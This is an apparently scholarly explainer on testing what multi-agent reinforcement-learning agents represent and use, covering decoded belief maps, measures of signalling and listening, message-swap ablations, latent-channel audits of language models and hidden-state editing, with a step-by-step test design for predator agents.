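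In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025), agents look for food and water on a 96×96 grid while avoiding predators. In some experiments, an extra loss trained the agents to predict their position relative to where they started. Linear decoders trained afterwards could estimate this position up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. Without the extra loss, the decoders did no better than chance.

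The position code that Simmons-Edler and colleagues decoded depended on an explicit training target, although they present their agents as evidence that memory and planning can emerge without an explicit model of the world. Without that target, the agents did worse in large arenas, but their movement patterns changed little. These agents may have navigated without tracking their position relative to the start, or may have stored it in a form that a linear decoder could not read.

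To find out what agents represent on their own, researchers have to keep the decoder's errors from training the agent's network. OpenAI Five's training program blocked the gradients from most of its forecasts. Wijmans and colleagues trained their decoder on agents that had already been trained, and Gregor and colleagues also kept their map decoder from affecting the network it read.

Decoded maps allow meaningful comparisons between differently trained networks because the map decoder does not train the networks themselves. In Gregor and colleagues' simulated city, the maps had a mean squared error of about 160 for a network trained to recognise the next view among alternatives, and about 117 for a network with an added memory that learned to generate views up to 12 steps ahead. This difference must come from how the networks and their memories were designed and trained.

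The equivalent test for BAMS would be to train new decoders of the same design on fully trained BAMS and BAMS-R agents. The score for BAMS-R would measure how much of the map agents learn from reward alone, and the difference between the two scores would measure what the map loss adds. Because the two kinds of agent move differently, each score should be calculated as the improvement over the average map from that agent's own games. Luo and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

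A decoder trained afterwards may also produce a blank or blurry map, even for a successful team, if the agents were trained without a map loss. Wijmans and colleagues could not convincingly decode floor plans from agents that had a depth camera, although such agents navigate well. They suspect that agents with sight can solve the task in simpler ways and do not need to build a map.

### The choice of coordinates

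Simmons-Edler and colleagues also tested whether their decoders could recover positions relative to the agent's own location and heading. These decoders performed at chance. Researchers who had tested only these coordinates might have concluded that the agents kept no record of where they had been.

The researchers suggest that the agents prefer to encode positions relative to the start, which could explain why they often return there. However, the extra loss had trained the agents on exactly this kind of position, so it may have caused the preference. The type of decoder also matters, because converting a position from one system to the other requires rotating it by the agent's direction, which a linear decoder generally cannot do even if the hidden state contains both the position and the direction.

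Converting the hidden state to a grid can be difficult even without rotation. Suppose a predator is in column 4 or 5 and the prey is one or two columns to its right. The hidden state has separate on-off entries for the predator's column and for the distance between the two animals. The prey is in column 6 if the predator is in column 4 and the distance is two, or if the predator is in column 5 and the distance is one.

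A linear decoder scores each combination by adding one weight for the column and another for the distance, so the scores of the two correct combinations have the same sum as the scores of the two incorrect ones. The decoder therefore cannot put both correct combinations above a threshold and both incorrect ones below it. A decoder with a hidden layer could separate them, but it would be doing the conversion itself.

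BAMS maps use fixed board coordinates, while Blumenkamp and Prorok's observations are centred on the agent. Researchers should try both coordinate systems, with separate controls for each, before concluding that information is missing.

### New team sizes and new boards

When BAMS agents trained in teams of five play in larger teams, they receive more messages, which changes their hidden states. In the earlier attention example with d = 64, the one matching sender gets 53% of the weight in a team of five but would get only 24% in a team of 15. Information about the prey would make up a smaller part of the combined message, and the resulting hidden state may be unlike any in the decoder's training data.

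If the prey layer looked faint in the larger team, the agent might have lost the information, or the decoder might be failing to extract it from a vector unlike those it was trained on, as can happen when an old interpreter is used on a retrained agent. Training a new decoder on games with 15 predators would help distinguish these cases. If the new decoder located the prey much better than the average map for such games, the information was there and the old decoder had missed it.

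A decoder's learned averages can also become outdated, as in the earlier example of the explored corner. The same could happen in Luo and colleagues' tests with obstacles. If the ground-truth map marks every obstacle, a decoder trained on boards with 20 obstacles would predict too many in the unknown regions of a board with 10 and too few in those of a board with 30, even if the agents played equally well on both.

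Wijmans and colleagues tested their decoder in houses that neither it nor the agents had seen in training. But these were all real houses with familiar kinds of rooms and corridors, and the researchers note that their results may not carry over to a drone flying through a forest. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) call for tests outside the training conditions for all methods that explain trained agents. For belief maps, that would mean scoring the maps separately for each team size and number of obstacles, against the average map for those conditions.

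## Testing whether agents act on what the map shows

A decoder may find the prey's position in a predator's hidden state even if the predator would make the same moves without that information. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, separate two properties of communicating agents that researchers had often run together:

- **Positive signalling.** An agent's messages over a game depend statistically on its observations or on its actions.
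- **Positive listening.** At least one message m changes what the receiver does, compared with a vector of zeros: ‖π(o, 0) − π(o, m)‖ > 0.

Here o is the receiver's observation, π is its policy, and the double bars denote the distance between the courses of play that would follow. Lowe and colleagues call both definitions very loose, since most agents with a channel will satisfy them to some degree, so what matters is how strongly they do.

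A decoder that beats its controls on an agent's messages shows that the agent is signalling, but to show that the receiver is listening, a researcher has to change the message and check whether the receiver acts differently.

### Messages that predicted actions but affected nobody

Lowe and colleagues found strong signalling with almost no listening in a very simple game. Two agents both see two payoff tables, which give their rewards for every combination of actions. They take turns sending each other one symbol, and then each chooses an action. The researchers drew new tables at random for every round, with 2, 4 or 8 actions per agent and 4, 6 or 10 symbols.

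After training, an agent's symbol helped predict its own next action. The researchers measured this with speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its action. They then trained new agents while replacing every message with a random symbol before it reached the other agents. The original messages could not help the other agents, but they predicted the sender's action just as well.

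| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random symbols delivered instead | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message layer left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The last two rows suggest the cause. In the normal design, one output layer picks the action and another picks the symbol, both from the same hidden layer. To act well, the network has to arrange its hidden vectors so that situations calling for different actions are easy to separate. A message layer using those vectors therefore tends to produce different symbols for different actions, even if its weights are random. Most of the effect disappears when separate networks pick the action and the symbol.

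The receivers also had little to gain from using the messages. They could see both payoff tables, and networks trained to predict the opponent's action did about as well without the message as with it.

### The causal influence of communication

To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues propose the causal influence of communication (CIC). The researcher pauses a game, holds the receiver's observation o fixed, feeds it each possible message in turn and records its action probabilities. Over T test games,

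CIC = (1/T) · Σ_games Σₘ Σₐ p(a, m) · log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m)) ].

Here p(m) is the probability that the sender would send m in this game, p(a, m) = p(m) · π(a | o, m), and p(a) is the sum of p(a, m) over all messages. The inner sums are the mutual information between the message and the receiver's action.

Suppose two messages are equally likely, and a receiver moves left with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. This game contributes 0.37, out of a maximum of 0.69 for two messages. If the receiver's probabilities were the same after both messages, the game would contribute 0.

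Suppose that in a second game the receiver stands on the other side of the target, so the same two messages have the opposite effect. That game also contributes 0.37. If we had pooled the two games before calculating, each message would have been followed by a left move half the time, and the result would have been 0. An older measure called instantaneous coordination pools games like this, so it can miss a receiver that combines messages with its own observations.

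The published averages for the three table sizes are 1.408, 1.797 and 2.303, close to the values that Lowe and colleagues report for a message with no effect, which are 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303. These no-effect values are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of symbols, so the published figures seem to include a constant that is not in the formula. Subtracting it leaves 0.022, 0.005 and 0.000, which means the messages had almost no effect on the agents' actions.

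The formula needs changes before it suits a team like BAMS. Nobody can list every vector of 64 numbers, so Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling messages from the sender's policy. In BAMS, however, only the gate is random. The hidden state determines the content, so sampling would produce only the actual message or a vector of zeros. Comparing those two shows whether the receiver responds to hearing from a teammate, but not whether the content matters. Testing the content requires messages from other situations. A predator may also act on a message several steps after it arrives, which a measure of the next action would miss.

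### Why a copied hidden state always signals

Lowe and colleagues conjecture that accidental signalling can occur whenever messages and actions come from shared layers. BAMS is an extreme case, because its messages are copies of the hidden state that determines the move probabilities. When the gate is open, anyone with the policy's weights can calculate the sender's move probabilities exactly from its message. The hidden state also depends on what the sender has seen. Open-gate messages therefore satisfy the definition of positive signalling even before training has made them useful, unless the hidden state never changes. Finding the prey's position in a message is evidence of what the sender remembers, but not of how the receiver behaves.

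If all the weights that connect incoming messages to the receiver's network are zero, the receiver cannot be listening. Larger weights do not prove that it is listening, though. In the matrix games, the weights on the messages were about as large as those on the payoff tables, although the messages had almost no effect.

### A navigator that listens only some of the time

An agent can also act on its partner's messages at some points in a game and ignore them at others. In *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents*, Patel, Wani and colleagues (2021) trained a navigator to find coloured cylinders in simulated copies of real buildings. The navigator has a camera and is given the colour of the next cylinder to find, but it has no map. Its partner, the oracle, has a map that shows the cylinders and the navigator's position and heading, but is not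 given the colour. They exchange two rounds of messages at every step. In one version, each message is a vector of two numbers.

With three cylinders to find, these teams found 63% of them. A navigator alone found 26%, and teams with random messages found 28%, so the messages matter overall.

A linear decoder identified the target colour, out of eight, from the navigator's first message 69.7% of the time. Another linear decoder used the oracle's second message to predict the angle between the navigator's heading and the goal. It chose among four ranges, from straight ahead to directly behind, and was right 58% of the time. Chance would be 25% if all four ranges were equally common. If they aren't, the decoder's advantage over chance may be smaller.

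In another version, the agents share a vocabulary of two words and send a probability for each. The oracle's messages fall into three groups, which roughly correspond to a goal behind the navigator, close in front of it, or further ahead. The navigator moved forward on 63.4% of steps after the signal for "further ahead" and on 43.9% after the signal for "behind". The navigator may be responding to the messages, but a goal in front of it is often visible, so it might walk towards the goal without any message.

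Patel and colleagues therefore intervened by having the oracle send random messages whenever the goal was in the navigator's view. The team's overall performance did not change. In a second experiment, they put a false goal in the building but left the oracle's map unchanged, so the messages conflicted with what the navigator's camera showed. The share of goals found dropped to 29%, compared with 63% to 87% in ordinary games, depending on the number of goals and the type of message. A score that also counts the length of the route dropped to 7%.

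They conclude that the navigator ignores the oracle once a goal is in view. The drop with the false goal is also consistent with a navigator that uses the messages but gives more weight to its camera, so the result with random messages is stronger evidence. The oracle's messages have the same distribution whether or not the goal is in view, so a decoder could display the goal's direction equally well in both cases, even though the navigator needs it only when the goal is out of view.

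The same could easily happen in the predator-prey game, where a predator with the prey in its own 3×3 patch doesn't need a teammate's report. A test that averages over all steps would understate how much predators listen while still searching.

### Removing, shuffling and swapping messages

The BEPAL ablations removed predictions from training, which produced different agents. Researchers test what trained agents use by keeping their networks fixed and changing only the messages they receive during play.

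| Replacement | What the receiver loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | the whole message | the receiver may never have met zeros in training |
| Random numbers | the content and the usual form | the input may be unlike any real message |
| Messages shuffled among teammates | the link between message and sender | no effect if the receiver just adds messages up |
| A message from another game | content about this game | many facts change at once |
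| A message with one fact changed | that fact only | hard to produce |

Lowe and colleagues warn against judging messages by how performance changes when they are set to zero. Neural networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs, so performance may drop even if the messages contained nothing useful. For BAMS, this is a bigger concern on the 7×7 board, where the communication rate was 1.00 and zeros would be unfamiliar. On the 12×12 board, the gates were shut on about 73% of steps, and a shut gate also delivers zeros, so the receivers were used to them.

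*Decentralized Master-Mind* (Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to reach separate goals on a grid without colliding. Before each move, the agents exchange messages in four rounds. Each message combines a learned vector, which nobody can interpret directly, with the sender's "intent", five numbers giving its preference for each possible move. The intent starts out random, and each agent revises it after every round. In mazes, the researchers replaced what fixed agents broadcast, while each agent went on updating its own intent as usual.

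Removing the learned vector from the agents' messages did little harm, but removing the intent made the success rate fall sharply as teams grew. Broadcasting the random starting intent in every round was about as bad. Those messages still contained an intent of the usual form, so unfamiliar input is unlikely to explain the drop, and the agents must depend on how their neighbours' intents develop. Shuffling the assembled messages among agents also hurt large teams. As Vyaltsev and colleagues point out, these tests measure what the trained agents rely on. Agents trained without the intent from the start might have learned to manage without it.

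Shuffling the messages would be uninformative in BAMS if all five predators receive the same five messages, because reordering them leaves the attention module's weighted sum unchanged.

Testing BAMS therefore requires messages from other games. Suppose a researcher replaces predator 1's message with one from a predator that has just found the prey in the top left corner. If the receiver turns left, it may be responding to the prey, or to the sender's position and explored area, which the message also encodes. The researcher can then repeat the swap with a message from a predator that reached the same corner and found nothing there. Any difference between the receiver's moves after the two swaps is due mainly to the prey. The swapped message also has a different key, which changes how much attention the receiver gives it. Holding the attention weights at their original values would show how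 much of the effect comes from the content alone.

### What the 2026 audits found

Some language-model agents also send each other internal vectors instead of text, and researchers began to audit these channels in 2026. Their tests carry over to reinforcement-learning agents because, in both cases, a team may do better with a channel even if the receiver doesn't use what the vectors contain.

*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) examined systems in which a receiver gets the sender's key-value cache, the vectors a language model stores for the text it has processed. In one test, the sender was given a list of four invented name-and-code pairs, and the receiver was asked which name belonged to a given code. The model Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs when it received the right cache. When the cache came from a list that did not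 contain the answer, it got 23% to 25% right, about the rate expected from guessing among four options.

When the receiver got a cache from a different question, its accuracy dropped to between 11% and 12%, well below guessing. In about 64% of cases it gave the answer that would have been correct for the other question, so it was clearly using the cache's content.

The results were very different on standard benchmarks, where the receiver sees the whole question and could solve it alone. On a set of medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 percentage points, but replacing it with another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. Nearly all the benefit came from receiving some normal cache, whatever question it was about. A researcher who had tried only zeros might have concluded that the receiver depended on what the sender had worked out about the question.

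Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, adapt positive signalling, positive listening and CIC to such vectors. They replace the CIC formula above with the average distance between the receiver's output probabilities when it gets the right message and when it gets a message from another example, so they do not need a list of possible messages. The same calculation would work for a predator's move probabilities.

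They also split the total change in accuracy into two parts:

(right message − no message) = (other message − no message) + (right message − other message).

The first term on the right is the effect of getting any message, and the second is the effect of the message's specific content.

| Model and task | Total effect | Effect of any message | Effect of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school arithmetic | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
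| Qwen3-8B, school arithmetic | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, competition mathematics | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

For the smaller model on school arithmetic, the total is close to zero because two larger effects nearly cancel, so the total alone would wrongly suggest that the channel did nothing.

The individual figures are uncertain because each comes from only 40 to 100 questions. On the same arithmetic benchmark, Cheng and colleagues used 500 questions in each of five runs and found that the effect of the right content was within 2.8 points of zero for three sizes of Qwen3. The two audits used different questions, but the larger sample makes the small effect more credible. Zhang and Emu also found that a message can greatly change the receiver's output probabilities without improving its answers, so a message's influence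 on the receiver and its benefit to the answers need separate measures.

The October audit also predicted how the receiver should respond. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) trained a channel between language models that write by repeatedly revising a whole answer. Each message consists of four vectors of 128 numbers.

| Task | No message | Right message | Message from another example |
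|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of invented facts | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% |
| Looking up a code in the partner's table | 9.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Science questions with the evidence split up | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% |

On the science questions, the receiver did much worse with a wrong message than with none, so it must have been acting on the content. The researchers then changed a single fact on the sender's side but not the receiver's input. The receiver switched to the answer that matched the new fact in 72.9% of cases in the first task and in every case in the second. This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because a confused receiver would rarely give the one answer the researchers had predicted.

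Gazzaev and colleagues trained the channel to carry the relevant facts, much as the map loss trains a BAMS message, so their result does not show that agents trained on reward alone would develop such a channel. The timing of messages also mattered. A single message just before the answer raised accuracy on the science questions to 87.8%, but in the code task, where the partner first had to learn which code to look up, accuracy was only 10.8%. A test of a predator's messages should therefore cover several points in the game.

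### Editing the hidden state

A belief map reflects more than messages. To test whether an agent acts on its own hidden state, researchers can change that state's vector until the decoded map changes, then check whether the agent moves in a way that matches the new map.

Bush and colleagues did this with their Sokoban agent. Its memory has 32 numbers for each square of the board, and their linear decoder has a vector w_k of the same length for each answer k, such as "the agent will step here from the left" or "never". The decoder scores an answer by multiplying w_k with the square's numbers g and adding up the products. Adding the vector to the memory,

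g′ = g + w_k,

therefore makes the decoder more likely to give answer k for that square.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and it normally took the short one. At every step, they added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long route until the agent stepped there. In 200 other levels, they did the same with the route for pushing a box. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar length.

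| Layer of the memory edited | Agent's route, decoder's vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, decoder's vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The decoder's vectors worked much better than random ones, and in the published examples the plan decoded afterwards usually showed the new route. The comparison with random vectors is essential because they sent the agent the long way round in about 30% of the first set of levels. A 35% success rate for the decoder's vectors would therefore have been weak evidence that they had any special effect.

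Bush and colleagues also found edits that improved the agent's play. In another 200 levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor, and the agent normally solved none of them. Edits that marked the corridor as part of the agent's path, or the box as due to move out of the way, enabled it to solve levels it had always failed. This makes it very unlikely that the edits only disrupt the agent's play, which could otherwise have explained why it took the long route, the worse one.

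### How edits can mislead

An edit can be too strong. As Bush and colleagues multiplied their vectors by larger factors, the success rate eventually fell. They suggest that the edits had pushed the agent's memory outside the range it knew from training. Such an agent may behave oddly whatever the edit was meant to represent, so a change in behaviour counts as evidence that the agent acts on the map only if it is the predicted change.

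An edit can also change the map without affecting the agent's decision. In the corridor levels, editing the box's direction in the second layer worked no better than adding random vectors, although decoders could extract it from all three layers. The risk is larger for BAMS, because at least 57 independent directions of the hidden state have no immediate effect on the policy's scores. If the edit lies mostly in those directions, the prey's position on the map will change but the predator will behave as before. This would not prove that the predator ignores the prey's position, because it may also store the position in a form the edit did not change.

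The LSTM's cell state is a likely place for such a copy. The BAMS decoder does not use the cell state, so an edit guided by the decoder leaves it unchanged. At the next step, the LSTM may then write the old position back into the hidden state. Bush and colleagues avoided this problem by editing the cell state directly and repeating the edit at every step.

Finally, an edit may change the agent's moves directly, without changing anything that serves as a record of the prey's position. The BAMS policy is a single layer with weights W, so adding a vector δ to the hidden state changes the action scores by Wδ, wherever the predator is. If δ raises the score for "left", a predator to the right of the prey's new position will appear to pursue it, while a predator to the left would move away from it.

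### A full test for a predator

A test for a BAMS team on the 12×12 board can combine these precautions. Coordinates give the column from the left, then the row from the bottom. The prey is in the top right corner, at (12,12), and the edit should move it on the map to the top left corner, at (1,12). Using two top corners makes the prediction more specific, because a predator in the middle should switch from moving right to moving left, while moving up remains as useful as before.

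1. **Choose the moments.** Place the prey at (12,12) and run several hundred games. In each, pause when a distant predator's map shows the prey in the correct corner because of a teammate's message. Use only moments when the team has already explored both corners. Under Qiu's rule, an edited map that showed the prey in an unexplored cell would be unlike any in training.

2. **Find the edit.** Keep all network weights fixed and search for the vector δ that minimises

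   ‖D_prey(h + δ) − t‖² + λ · ‖D_rest(h + δ) − D_rest(h)‖² + μ · ‖δ‖².

D_prey is the decoded prey layer, and t is the same layer with the prey moved to (1,12). D_rest stands for the other layers, which should not change. The last term keeps the edit small, and λ and μ balance the three aims.

3. **Check the edit.** A second decoder, trained separately, should also show the prey at (1,12). Otherwise the edit may only exploit a quirk of the first decoder. The length of δ should not exceed the usual distance between real hidden states from similar moments with the prey in the two corners.

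4. **Continue the game.** Run copies from the same moment with the same random draws: one unedited, one with δ, and 20 with random vectors of the same length as δ. Block incoming messages for the next five steps in every copy, because a teammate standing on the prey would otherwise correct the edit. On this board, predators are used to silence.

5. **Record the moves.** Note the move probabilities at once and the predator's position after five steps. The LSTM may need a step or more to turn the new prey position into a new direction of travel.

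The predictions depend on where the predator stands:

| Predator's cell | Useful moves before the edit | Useful moves after the edit | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6,6) | right, up | left, up | less right, more left |
| (6,12) | right | left | right becomes left |
| (1,6) | right, up | up | less right, more up |

The predator at (1,6) is a control to check whether the edit changes the scores directly. It is already in the leftmost column, so if the edit makes it try to move left, the effect did not come from a change in the prey's position.

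Random vectors are a fairly weak control here. On average, at most 7/64 of a random vector's squared length lies in directions that affect the policy's seven scores, so many random edits will have no immediate effect. The test should also include an edit found by the same method and scaled to the same length that changes something irrelevant, such as a distant teammate's position.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after five steps the predators that started at (6,6) are left of their starting column in 6% of unedited games, 70% of games with the prey edit, 10% with random vectors and 12% with the teammate edit. If the predators at (6,12) and (1,6) also change as predicted, the result is strong evidence that the information shown in the prey layer guides the predators' moves. Other results would have different explanations:

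| Result of the prey edit | Most likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Predators turn left, but equally often after the control edits | Any disturbance has this effect | Use a smaller edit |
| Predators at (1,6) also try to move left | The edit changes the move scores directly | Search for an edit that leaves the current scores unchanged |
| Predators stand still or wander | The hidden state is outside its normal range | Use a smaller edit |
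| The map returns to (12,12) after a step | The cell state still contains the old position | Edit the cell state too, or repeat the edit |
| The map stays at (1,12), but predators keep going right | The policy uses another record of the prey, or none | Swap the teammate's message instead |

In the last case, the researcher would go back to the moment before the teammate's message arrived and deliver a message from a game with the prey at (1,12). The predator's own network then updates both its hidden state and its cell state, so no copy of the old position remains. If the predator now turns left, it does use the prey's position, and the earlier edit missed the copy it relies on. If it still goes right although its map shows the prey on the left, the predator is not using the information in the prey layer at that point in the game.
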